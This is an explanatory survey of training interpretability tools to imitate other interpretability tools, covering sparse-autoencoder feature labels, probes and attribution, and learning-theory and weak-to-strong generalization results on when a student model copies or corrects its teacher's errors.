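# Training Interpretability Tools to Imitate Other Interpretability Tools

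## What it means to train one interpretability tool on another

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks. A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms these lists layer by layer, and ends with a prediction of the next word. The rules for these steps come from training rather than from the model's developers, and nobody can simply read them directly. Researchers therefore build tools that describe what the numbers stand for or measure which of them matter for a given output.

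Many of these tools are slow or expensive, and some need a large collection of texts before they produce anything. To avoid this, several groups have run an existing tool on thousands of cases and trained a second model to produce such answers directly. The existing tool's mistakes end up in the training data. The second model may repeat them, or it may become more accurate than the tool it learned from.

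### One feature and its label

Layer 9 of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, has a pattern of internal activity that appears when the text contains phrases such as "rather than" or "not". Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts descriptions of such patterns, wrongly describes this one as "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) came across this description while using the site's descriptions both to train and to test language models for *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*.

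Suppose this description is included in a training set. Llama-3.1-8B is then the *target model*, the network whose workings someone wants to explain. The labelling procedure that produced the Neuronpedia entry is the *teacher*, and the model trained to reproduce the teacher's descriptions is the *student*.

One network can fill two of these roles. Some of the students Li and colleagues trained started as copies of the target model. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) leave the target model unchanged and train only a small adapter in front of it, so the student is the target model plus the adapter. The simplest useful adapter rescales and shifts a vector before it enters the target model, and for Llama-3.1-8B it has 4,097 adjustable numbers.

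### The tools themselves

An *activation* is the vector, or list of numbers, that a network computes at a given layer for a given token (a word or piece of a word). In Llama-3.1-8B, it has 4,096 entries. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the residual stream, the main channel for these vectors, as a shared memory to which each part of the network adds its output.

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a property from activations, for instance whether a review is positive. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a learned weight and adds up the products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to work by Alain and Bengio in 2016. A probe that classifies well shows that the activation contains the information. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, it does not show that the network relies on that information.

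Single entries of an activation are hard to interpret, because networks represent more concepts than a vector has entries and spread them over overlapping directions. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo this. It rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, the reconstruction is

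x̂ ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + b

Each *feature* i has a fixed direction vᵢ and a strength fᵢ that depends on the text, and b is a constant offset. Training makes x̂ resemble x while penalizing the total strength, so that only a few features have nonzero strength at once. The "rather than" pattern is one of about 131,000 features at its layer.

An SAE finds directions but does not name them. An *auto-interp label* is a short description that a language model writes for a feature after reading texts that activate it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline that first runs the target model on 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, the pipeline picks 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which the feature is active, marks the active tokens, and asks a larger model to describe what the excerpts have in common.

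*Attribution* assigns a score to each input or internal part for its contribution to an output. A simple way to get this score is to delete the input or part and see how the output changes. Li and colleagues added a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question, then removed it and recorded whether the target model's answer changed.

*Activation patching* changes activations inside a network. A researcher runs the model on "Paris is the capital of", then runs it again with one activation replaced by the corresponding activation from a run on "Rome is the capital of". If the model's answer switches from France to Italy, that activation carried information the answer depends on.

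### What the student minimizes

Li and colleagues put all of this into one scheme. Let q be a question about the target model M, and T(M, q) the teacher's answer. The student then minimizes

L = −E[ log p( T(M, q) | q ) ]

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's answer given the question, and E is the average over questions. The loss on a question is zero if this probability is 1, and about 4.6 if it is 1 in 100. For an answer in words, the probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the loss is the sum of the losses on each token.

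In the running example, q asks which inputs activate a certain direction at layer 9, and T(M, q) is the phrase about technical terms. Each training step makes the student slightly more likely to write exactly that phrase when given that direction. The target model M affects the loss through the direction in q and through the teacher's answer, but the loss does not compare the student's answer with M's behaviour. It therefore rewards the student for reproducing the teacher's answer even when that answer is wrong.

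When the teacher's output is a number, such as an attribution score, the usual choice is the squared difference between the student's prediction s(q) and the teacher's value:

L = E[ ( s(q) − T(M, q) )² ]

The two losses have different effects when the teacher gives different answers to questions that look the same to the student. Squared error pulls the student toward the mean of those answers, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel. Text answers can't be averaged this way, and a student that minimizes the first loss learns to give each wording about as often as the teacher did. Whoever runs the student can then either sample from these wordings or take the most likely one.

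*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses both losses in one system. The student learns feature descriptions with the text loss, and a separate component learns with squared error to translate a smaller language model's activations into a larger model's format.

The designer has some choice over whether a teacher's output is treated as text or as a number. Activation patching naturally yields a number, the size of the change in the target model's output. Li and colleagues instead trained their students to state in words whether the output changes, and to what. This discards some detail, because a patch that makes "France" less likely but leaves it as the top answer counts as no change.

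### Why not simply run the teacher?

The usual reason to train one interpretability tool to imitate another is cost, though the figures vary a great deal. Paulo and colleagues estimate that their pipeline can label a million features for $200. The SAEs that Li and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B have roughly 4.2 million features over 32 layers, so at that rate a full set of labels would cost less than $1,000, which hardly justifies training a replacement.

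More careful teachers can cost more. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system that proposes a label, tests it on real activations and revises it. This costs $0.006 per feature with a small commercial model and up to $0.13 with the best models, so labeling 4.2 million features would cost between $25,000 and roughly half a million dollars. Checking labels can also cost more than writing them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), $45 of the $50 spent on 540 features went to scoring. A student still needs labels to learn from, tens of thousands of them in the experiments of Li and colleagues, so training one saves money only when there are many more features than that to explain.

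Speed is a better argument than the price per label. Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-explaining SAE features* that the standard method has to store a feature's activations on millions of tokens before anyone can look for a pattern in them. Meng and colleagues stress that each new SAE requires the whole procedure again. Their student reads a short fixed prompt together with one direction and writes at most 15 tokens. The gain is less obvious for activation patching, because a student as large as the target model needs about as much computation to answer as the patched run does. Li and colleagues had a different motive for imitating patching. They wanted to know whether a model can learn to describe its own computations, and whether it does so better than another model would.

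The teacher also cannot process some cases at all. In one SAE with 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features never became active in their 10 million tokens, so the pipeline has no texts to summarize for them. A student that works from the direction alone will still produce a description, which can be useful but will mislead readers if it is wrong.

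### Student and teacher work from different evidence

Most students of this kind never receive the texts that the auto-interp teacher does. Li and colleagues instead insert the feature's direction into the student's input where an ordinary word's vector would go. Meng and colleagues add it to the student's activations at the last four tokens of the prompt, and the rest of the input is the same for every feature.

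A feature's direction and a set of excerpts contain different information. Kharlapenko and colleagues had tried to get descriptions directly from directions, without any training, by asking a model for the meaning of a word and putting the feature's direction in the word's place. This method made different errors from auto-interp. For a feature active on words beginning with "Char", the model produced descriptions related to charity and charm, whereas a reader of the example texts would have noticed the shared spelling at once.

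The difference in evidence also limits what a student can copy. If the teacher mislabelled the "rather than" feature because of something peculiar in the 40 excerpts, the student has no access to that peculiarity. It can memorize that one wrong label, but it can repeat the mistake on a new feature only if the teacher gave similarly wrong labels to similar directions.

### How a teacher can be wrong

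A *random error* varies from case to case and averages out over similar cases. Perhaps the excerpts for the "rather than" feature happened to come from programming manuals, and another draw would have led to a correct label. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured how such draws affect the scores that rate how well a label fits its feature, changing only the random choice of texts. On three of the four scoring methods, the ten highest-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the ten from another about as much as expected by chance. The wording of the labels stayed fairly similar across the conditions tested, so a student trained to predict the scores would have noisier targets than one trained to produce the labels.

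A *systematic error* goes in the same direction on similar cases, and drawing new texts does not remove it. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested labels that name a topic or meaning by presenting the same sentences in several languages. Such a label implies that the feature responds to that meaning in any language. The features failed to respond to Serbian versions up to four times as often as they failed to respond to English rewordings, and they missed Serbian sentences more often in Cyrillic script than in Latin script. The labels therefore repeatedly overstate how broadly these features respond, and a reader cannot tell this from their wording.

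A *blind spot* is something in the target model that the teacher never reports. Auto-interp describes the texts that activate a feature, but some features are easier to understand by their effects. Paulo and colleagues mention a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a similar case, a feature labeled "AI self-disclaimer". When the researchers amplified it and had language models describe the resulting text, the descriptions were about a structure that recurred across topics and that the original label had left out.

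We can't tell from one wrong label whether the phrase about technical terms came from an unlucky sample of excerpts or whether the pipeline regularly describes the subject of a text instead of the function of a word in it. Finding out would require relabeling the feature with fresh excerpts and checking the labels of other features that mark contrast.

### Fidelity and accuracy

*Fidelity* is how closely the student agrees with the teacher. *Accuracy* is how well an explanation matches the target model, regardless of the teacher's explanation. The teacher's explanation of the "rather than" feature, the phrase about technical terms, is wrong, so a student that repeats it has perfect fidelity but is inaccurate. A student that writes "expressions of contrast" has no fidelity, even though its explanation is correct.

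The field's vocabulary tends to blur the difference between matching a reference label and being correct. Li and colleagues and He and colleagues call the Neuronpedia labels in their training data ground truth, although Li and colleagues also test descriptions against the feature's real activations. Meng and colleagues measure agreement with reference labels but state that it does not establish correctness, and they warn that their student may inherit errors from the labels.

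Before training, Meng and colleagues inspected 200 randomly chosen features of one SAE for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. For 155 of them, the example texts showed no coherent pattern, so hardly any label could have been right. The existing label was accurate for 23 of the remaining 45. Meng and colleagues therefore had a language model filter the labels and trained only on those that passed. The teacher in their experiment is thus the labelling pipeline together with the filter, and its labels contain fewer errors than the raw ones.

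A label can describe a feature accurately without distinguishing it from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, shows that many distinct features share the same description and estimates that the average label supplies only 70% of the information needed to identify its feature. Even if a student reproduces every such label, its user may still be unable to tell those features apart.

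If each answer is counted as either right or wrong, the student's accuracy minus the teacher's equals the share of cases in which only the student is right minus the share in which only the teacher is right. For example, a teacher might label 70 of 100 cases correctly, and a student might agree with it on 80. If all 20 disagreements correct the teacher's mistakes, the student gets 90 right. If they all replace a correct label with a wrong one, it gets 50 right. Fidelity is 80% in both cases. A student with perfect fidelity can do no better than its teacher, so any improvement has to come from disagreement. Evidence is therefore needed on whether the disagreements fall mainly on the teacher's mistakes, and for which of the three kinds of error they do.

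## What learning theory says about copying an imperfect teacher

Learning theorists have studied when a student's disagreements with its teacher are mostly improvements, usually under the name *weak-to-strong generalization*. In weak-to-strong generalization, a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels becomes more accurate than the weaker model. The proofs cover simple students, often linear ones, and few of the theorists had interpretability in mind.

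### Random errors cancel and bias stays

Take a teacher whose output is a number, such as an attribution score, and a group of cases that look the same to the student. The student has to give all of them one answer, s. If the teacher's labels T in this group have mean m and variance v, the student's expected squared error against the labels is

E[ (s − T)² ] = (s − m)² + v

The variance does not depend on s, so expected squared error is lowest when the student's answer s equals m, the teacher's average answer.

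Suppose the true score is 0.40 for every case in the group and the teacher's labels scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.20. A single label is typically off by about 0.20. The mean of 100 independent labels has a standard error of 0.20/√100 = 0.02, so a student that learns this mean from the teacher's noisy labels typically has about a tenth of the teacher's error.

If the teacher also overestimates every score by 0.10, the mean of its labels approaches 0.50. The student's mean squared error is 0.10² + 0.02² = 0.0104 with 100 labels and 0.010004 with 10,000, so the additional labels barely reduce it. The student still has a lower error than the teacher, whose mean squared error is 0.10² + 0.20² = 0.05, but only because the student removes random error.

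Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, put this in general form, in order to justify training networks on cheap, noisy estimates of attribution scores. Let L be the student's mean squared distance from the truth and L̃ its mean squared distance from the teacher's labels. N is the variance of the noise and B the squared bias, both averaged over inputs. Then

(√(L̃ − N) − √B)² ≤ L ≤ (√(L̃ − N) + √B)²

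When the teacher is unbiased, L equals L̃ − N, so minimizing the distance from the labels also minimizes the distance from the truth. If the teacher is biased, a student that matches the teacher's average perfectly has an error of exactly B, and one that doesn't match it perfectly can have a larger or smaller error. For example, if the student is 0.05 away from the teacher's average and the bias is 0.10, its distance from the truth is between 0.05 and 0.15, depending on the direction in which it deviates.

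Noise still slows learning. For a linear student, Covert and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining error that grows with the variance of the noise and shrinks with the number of training steps. In the example, if the standard deviation doubles to 0.40, the student needs 400 labels instead of 100 to reach a standard error of 0.02. This calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. An unlucky choice that affects all 100 labels in the same way acts like a bias.

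### Scattered and shared mistakes in categories

Averaging works for categories too. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) builds on a known result about a family of losses that includes squared error and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For each loss in this family, the best single prediction is the mean of the labels. With categories, this mean is how often the teacher gives each answer.

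A student's accuracy depends on how it turns the frequencies of its teacher's answers into an answer of its own. Suppose a teacher is right in 40% of a group of similar cases and spreads its mistakes evenly over six wrong answers, at 10% each. A student that has learned these frequencies and always gives the most likely answer is right every time. If the teacher's mistakes are all the same wrong answer, that answer has 60% of the labels, and the same student is wrong every time. A student that samples from the frequencies is right 40% of the time in both situations, no better than the teacher.

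Free text complicates this because the training loss depends on wording, not meaning. Suppose that across similar cases the teacher describes a feature correctly 60% of the time, using five phrasings at 12% each, and uses a wrong stock phrase 20% of the time. The stock phrase is the single most likely description, even though most of the labels are right. Sampling several descriptions and grouping them by meaning would avoid the problem.

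### A bound that uses disagreement

So far the student could only give one answer to a whole group. Real students fit a function to many different inputs at once, and the shape of the functions available to them matters. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a simple bound for this situation. Write d(g, h) for the mean squared difference between the answers of two functions over all inputs, f for the truth, T for the teacher and S for the student. Then

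d(S, f) ≤ d(T, f) − d(S, T)

The student's squared error is at most the teacher's squared error minus the squared disagreement between the two. This bound holds if the student is the closest fit to the teacher within a convex class of functions that contains the true function. A class is convex if blending any two of its functions gives another function in the class. Linear probes satisfy this because they are linear functions of a fixed set of activations. The teacher can be any function.

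The proof is geometric. Each function is a point, and the student's class is a convex region that contains the true function f but not the teacher T. The student S is the point in the region nearest to T. Because the region is convex, a small step from S toward f stays inside it and so cannot end closer to T. The angle at S between the lines to T and f must therefore be at least 90 degrees. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the opposite side is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides. Since d is squared distance, this gives the bound d(T, f) ≥ d(S, f) + d(S, T).

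If the student's class is the horizontal axis of a plane and the truth is at the origin, the student has the same horizontal coordinate as the teacher and a vertical coordinate of zero.

| Teacher's position | Teacher's squared error | Squared disagreement | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5) | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| (3, 4) | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| (5, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The three teachers are equally accurate, but their students range from perfect to no better than the teacher. In the last row, the student's model class can represent the teacher's error exactly, so a student that fits the labels copies the whole error. The overestimate of 0.10 was an error of this kind, since any model that can add a constant to its output can reproduce it.

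The bound can fail if the truth lies outside the class. If the truth moves to (0, 2) and the teacher's error stays at (3, 4), the teacher is at (3, 6) and the student ends up at (3, 0), with a squared error of 13. The student's squared disagreement with the teacher is 36, which is more than the teacher's squared error of 25, so the simple bound would make the student's squared error negative. Charikar and colleagues add a correction for such cases that grows with the distance between the truth and the class, and further terms to account for a limited number of labels.

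They also tested the bound on predictions of molecular properties. The strong student was a large pretrained network with a new linear layer, and the teachers were eight much smaller networks. On one dataset, the simple bound (the teacher's error minus the disagreement) ranged from 0.90 to 1.20, while the students' actual errors ranged from 1.07 to 1.24. The bound was somewhat too optimistic, but the student with the lowest predicted error also had the lowest actual error.

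In another of their experiments, they swapped the roles so that the better network taught the worse one, and the disagreement matched the student's *loss* of accuracy. The same happened without a swap when they pretrained both networks on little data, because the larger network then learned the worse representation. A large disagreement can therefore mean a large improvement or a large deterioration, depending on which network has the better representation.

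Language models with a softmax output, which turns scores into probabilities, do not form a convex class. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the bound to classification by blending k students, with an extra error term that vanishes as k grows. Xu and colleagues require neither that the class is convex nor that it contains the truth. They consider many teachers trained on different data samples and ask which of them could have produced a given student. For squared error, their version of the bound is exact if the student matches the average of these teachers, and the gain is then the teachers' variation around that average. Any mistake that all of these teachers share is also in the average, so it remains in the student.

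### Which errors look random to the student

In the table, whether an error vanishes or survives depends on the student as much as on the teacher. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) gives an example. The correct answer y has variance 1. The teacher has access only to a noisy version of it, √0.6·y + √0.4·ζ, where ζ is unrelated noise. Its best prediction is about 0.6y + 0.49ζ, with a squared error of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. The 0.16 comes from understating y by 40%, and the 0.24 from the noise.

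The student's representation contains y and nothing that would predict ζ on a new input. The student therefore learns to predict 0.6y, which removes the noise but keeps the full understatement, leaving an error of 0.16. It also fits its training labels almost perfectly, by memorizing the noise in coordinates that have almost no influence on its predictions for new inputs.

If the excerpts cause an error in an auto-interp label, and that error can't be predicted from the feature's direction, it is random to the student, even if the teacher would repeat it every time it was given those excerpts.

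A teacher's blind spots are harder for a student to overcome. Suppose the truth is 3x₁ + 2x₂, with x₁ and x₂ unrelated, and the teacher can read only x₁, so it answers 3x₁. A student that reads both inputs learns a weight of 3 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, because the labels don't vary with x₂. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, prove that for linear models in general, the student doesn't learn any part of the truth that it could represent but the teacher could not, even with infinite data.

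The result does not carry over to every nonlinear model. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses a nonlinear setting in which the student learns the easy features of the task from its teacher and relies on its own pretraining for the hard features, which the teacher cannot capture. An extensively pretrained language model may be in this position. Whether it has also learned enough about another network's activations, or its own, is an empirical question.

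*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that it is impossible in general to tell from the outputs alone whether a student has improved on its teacher. In the paper's example, the inputs u, z and v are independent and each is +1 or −1. The teacher answers 2u + z + v, and the student, which cannot use v, learns 2u + z. If the truth is ½u + v, the student is worse than the teacher, with a mean squared error of 4.25 against 3.25. If the truth is −½u − v, the student is better, with 8.25 against 11.25. The teacher's labels and the student's answers are the same in both cases, and their squared disagreement is always 1, so telling the cases apart requires correct labels.

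Xue and colleagues are more optimistic about prediction without labels. They measure how much of the student's representation lies outside what the teacher can express. This measure correlated strongly with the student's error across several experiments, including ones with 52 language models. The two results are compatible because a measure can rank typical teachers well and still fail to show whether one particular student is better than its teacher. Li and Cai prove that the number of correct labels needed to choose among several teachers depends on how many differences between the resulting students remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation. A modest set of verified answers may therefore be enough.

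### Correction by similar cases

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) explain how a student classifier can outperform its teacher without averaging out noise. They point out that when the teacher is a model, no random process corrupts its labels, since it gives each input a fixed answer, right or wrong. Their explanation relies on *neighbours*, inputs similar enough to deserve the same answer, such as two paraphrases of one film review.

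The first mechanism is label correction. Suppose that wrongly labelled cases have many correctly labelled neighbours, and that the student gives neighbours the same answer. If the student repeated one of the teacher's mistakes, it would also get many of the correctly labelled neighbours wrong, so it would have a lower training loss if it corrected the mistake.

How well this works depends on a number c, the *expansion*. If c is 0.8, any sufficiently large group that makes up half of the correctly labelled cases has neighbours among at least 40% of the wrongly labelled ones. Let α be the share of wrong labels among cases with the same correct answer, and write err for the share of these cases on which two labellings differ. For a student that always treats neighbours alike, the bound is

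err(S, f) ≤ err(S, T) + α(1 − 1.5c)

If the teacher's error rate is α = 0.20, c = 0.8 and the student disagrees with 15% of the teacher's labels, the student's error is at most 11%, about half the teacher's. With c = 0, the bound rises to 35%. The theorem also requires that fewer than half of the labels are wrong and that the student fits the labels reasonably well. A more general version covers students that treat most neighbours alike, which is more realistic for a neural network.

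In the second mechanism, *coverage expansion*, a student that treats neighbouring cases alike extends the teacher's labels to cases the teacher left unlabelled. To prove their stronger bound, Lang and colleagues assume that unlabelled cases have neighbours among both the correctly and the wrongly labelled cases. If unlabelled cases had mainly wrongly labelled neighbours, the student would give them the wrong label too.

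An experiment on film reviews tested this with a very crude teacher. The teacher labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly, and would then be no better than the teacher. The experiment's student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained text representation, which cannot isolate the two words so easily.

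For negative reviews, the measured expansion was 0.85, and the student's error was 4%, compared with the teacher's 11%. For positive reviews, the expansion was only 0.50, and the student did slightly worse than the teacher, with 35% error compared with 33%. The bound had predicted this difference. On reviews the teacher had not labelled, the student's errors were 16% and 29%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. These are the worst results from five training runs on a single dataset, and the researchers could only estimate the expansion with a heuristic search.

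*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) suggests that helpful neighbours come from cases that contain both an easy pattern, which the teacher recognizes, and a hard one, which only the student can use. The student learns the hard pattern from these cases and can then apply it where the easy pattern is missing. For feature descriptions, the teacher might correctly label contrast features whose excerpts make the contrast obvious, and the student might learn what those features' directions have in common.

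### More labels and longer training can hurt

In the first example, more labels never did any harm, but they can when the noise is in the teacher's weights. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a teacher fitted by linear regression to noisy data and a student fitted in the same way to the teacher's answers. The noise in the data affected the weights the teacher learned, so the same noise affects every answer it gives. With as many labels as there are weights, the student can reproduce the teacher exactly, including its errors.

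With fewer labels, the student cannot recover all the weights, so it loses some of the teacher's noise and some of the teacher's knowledge. It beats the teacher only if the number of labels is in an intermediate range or, in some cases, in one of two separate ranges. A student with more capacity than its teacher can also be limited by its own size, and then more labels do help.

The length of training has a similar effect. Wu and colleagues show that a linear student learns some directions in its representation much earlier than others. It copies the teacher's error in full in the directions it has learned, and very little of it in the rest. If the true signal lies mostly in the early directions, stopping at the right time avoids copying most of the noise. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, find the same pattern in a small nonlinear network trained on plentiful data,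 where the student corrects labels early and can get worse with further training. However, a close fit to the training labels is not always a bad sign, since the memorized noise in Xue and colleagues' example did no harm.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a simple network without pretraining can surpass a smaller teacher. For a broad class of models, it also proves two limits that no stopping rule can overcome. The student's error can approach zero only if the teacher's does, and a teacher slightly better than chance cannot produce a student with a small error.

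*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) identifies conditions under which the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, the best this limit permits. If we ignore constants and count an uninformative answer as an error of 1, a teacher with an error of 0.10 could produce a student with an error of 0.01, but a teacher with an error of 0.90 could only produce one with an error of 0.81. The paper also describes conditions under which the student does not improve at all.

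### A ceiling on agreement

All of this assumes that the student can at least come close to the teacher's average answer. How closely it can match individual answers depends on its inputs. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (Meng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which the teacher has far more information than the student. The task is to decide which medical test to order next. The teacher is given the correct diagnosis and the results of tests that nobody has ordered yet, and it uses these to calculate which test would improve the prediction most. The student is given only the results so far.

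Several teacher answers can therefore go with the same student input. Let x be what the student receives and a* the teacher's choice. The highest agreement that any student with one fixed answer per input can reach is

E[ maxₐ P(a* = a | x) ]

If the teacher chooses test A in 50% of cases, test B in 30% and test C in 20%, and all these cases look identical to the student, the student can do no better than always choose A, which matches the teacher half the time. The formula averages this over all inputs. For squared error, the corresponding limit is the variance of the teacher's answers among cases that look the same to the student.

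Meng, Ding and colleagues estimated the ceiling from how often the teacher made the same choice for a case's nearest neighbours. Their estimates ranged from 0.30 to 0.53 across datasets. Changing the student's architecture changed its accuracy by only about one percentage point on average, which supports their view that missing information is the main obstacle. A student trained on the test cases' own labels closed between 16% and 54% of the gap to the teacher, so a substantial part of the gap may have other causes on some datasets.

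On a dataset of brain tumour patients, the same method achieved 90% of the possible gain in diagnostic accuracy at less than a quarter of the cost of ordering every test. The ceiling limits how closely a student can match its teacher, but a student well below perfect agreement can still be useful. For feature descriptions, a ceiling helps if it stops the student from copying quirks of the excerpts, but does harm if the excerpts contain something the student needs. For example, a description based on the direction alone missed the shared spelling of words beginning with "Char".

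### Do the assumptions hold for explanations?

Attribution scores estimated by random sampling come closest to the first example. Many of these estimators are unbiased by construction, and each case gets its own random draw, so a student can average out the noise. The result is then accurate by the score's definition, but it still misses anything important about the target model that the definition leaves out.

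Auto-interp labels fit less well. Van der Ben and colleagues found that their wording is fairly stable, which suggests that there is limited random error to remove and that a wrong label would often be wrong again if regenerated. Karne found that some labels are too broad. A student can easily reproduce this error by describing a topic without mentioning a language, so the theory predicts that it will.

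The disagreement bound applies most directly to linear probes trained with squared error, and even for them, the assumption that the truth lies within the student's class may not hold. The bound does not apply directly to a language model that writes descriptions. It is also unclear whether the student has the better representation. A student that starts as a copy of the target model may have an advantage in reading that model's activations. Without that advantage, its disagreements with the teacher could just as well be new mistakes as corrections.

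Label correction needs neighbouring directions that deserve the same description, and a teacher that labels most of them correctly. SAEs contain many features that share a description, although McCann's results show that such features can still differ in ways the description leaves out. The second condition is doubtful for raw labels. The theorem requires more than half of them to be right, and only just over half were right for the coherent features inspected in *SAEVerbalizer*. Filtering should raise this share, but the wrong labels that get through are ones that a language model accepted as plausible, and they may well resemble one another more than the ones it rejected.

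## Distillation and weak-to-strong experiments with ordinary labels

Most of the direct evidence on whether students copy their teachers' mistakes comes from ordinary tasks, such as judging film reviews, solving chess puzzles or classifying particle collisions. Researchers know the right answers, so they can check which is right when student and teacher disagree.

### Small models teaching large ones

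Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the phenomenon in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know how people could supervise future AI systems more capable than themselves, so they used small language models in place of the people. They fine-tuned a small model (continued its training on a narrower task) with correct labels for half of a dataset. The small model then labelled the other half, and a larger model learned from those labels. To find out how well the larger model could have done, they also fine-tuned it on correct labels. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

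Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the larger model trained on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the teacher's labels worked as well as correct ones.

In one of their smaller experiments, the teacher was AlexNet, an old image classifier, and the students were linear probes on two newer networks trained on unlabeled images.

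| Student's network | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

With ResNet-50, the student gained 4.1 of a possible 7.1 points, or 58%. With ViT-B/8, it gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points. The ViT-B/8 student is more accurate but has the lower PGR, because it had more to gain. We therefore can't use PGR to judge how far to trust a student's answers. When the teacher's accuracy is close to the ceiling, a small change in the teacher, student or ceiling accuracy also changes PGR a lot. Wu and colleagues still use PGR in 2026, but treat it separately from whether the student beats its teacher.

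### Language, chess and human preferences

The results varied widely by task. Burns and colleagues turned 22 language datasets, on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when their teachers were very weak, and the largest students often recovered more than half. PGR rose with the size of both the teacher and the student.

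In chess, the models had to find the best first move in a puzzle. PGR was close to zero for the smallest teachers and exceeded 40% for some teacher-student pairs of similar size. For a given teacher, larger students recovered less of the gap. Some large students with very weak teachers did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Training in small steps, with each model teaching a slightly larger one, improved results in chess but helped little on the language tasks.

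The third task was reward modelling, or predicting which of two chatbot responses a human rater prefers. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. The researchers could not explain why students did so much worse on this task than on the language tasks.

### The confidence loss

Plain imitation rewards a student for repeating its teacher's mistakes. To counteract this, Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for holding on to its own answer:

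L = (1 − α) · CE(s, T) + α · CE(s, ŝ)

Here s is the student's probability for "yes", T is the teacher's, and ŝ is s rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is lowest when s equals the target. The formula amounts to training the student on a blended target, (1 − α)T + αŝ.

Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 20%, the student gives it 90%, and α is 0.75. The target is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80. Plain imitation would pull the student from 90% toward 20% and reverse its answer, whereas the confidence loss only pulls it toward 80%. Training starts with α at zero so that the student first learns from the teacher what the task is.

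With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students it did slightly worse than plain imitation, probably because the added term reinforces the student's own predictions, and a weak student's predictions are more often wrong.

The method also requires knowing what share of the answers are "yes". Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets, so they set the rounding threshold to count half of the examples in each batch as "yes". Free-text descriptions of features have no known balance of this kind, so the method does not transfer to them directly.

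### Learning the teacher's mistakes

Students began to copy the teacher's mistakes early in training. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the training data once. On the language tasks, stopping each run at its most accurate point would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points over the final model, and by about 10 points over stopping when agreement with the teacher's labels on held-out data was highest. Finding the most accurate point requires the correct answers, so Burns and colleagues do not count this as a usable method.

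Agreement rates also show the copying. With plain imitation, agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, which is only possible if student and teacher share some mistakes. Larger students had more capacity to learn their teachers' mistakes but repeated fewer of them than smaller students did. The researchers suspect that one pretrained model has trouble fitting another's errors, at least from limited data, and warn that future models may be much better at imitating people.

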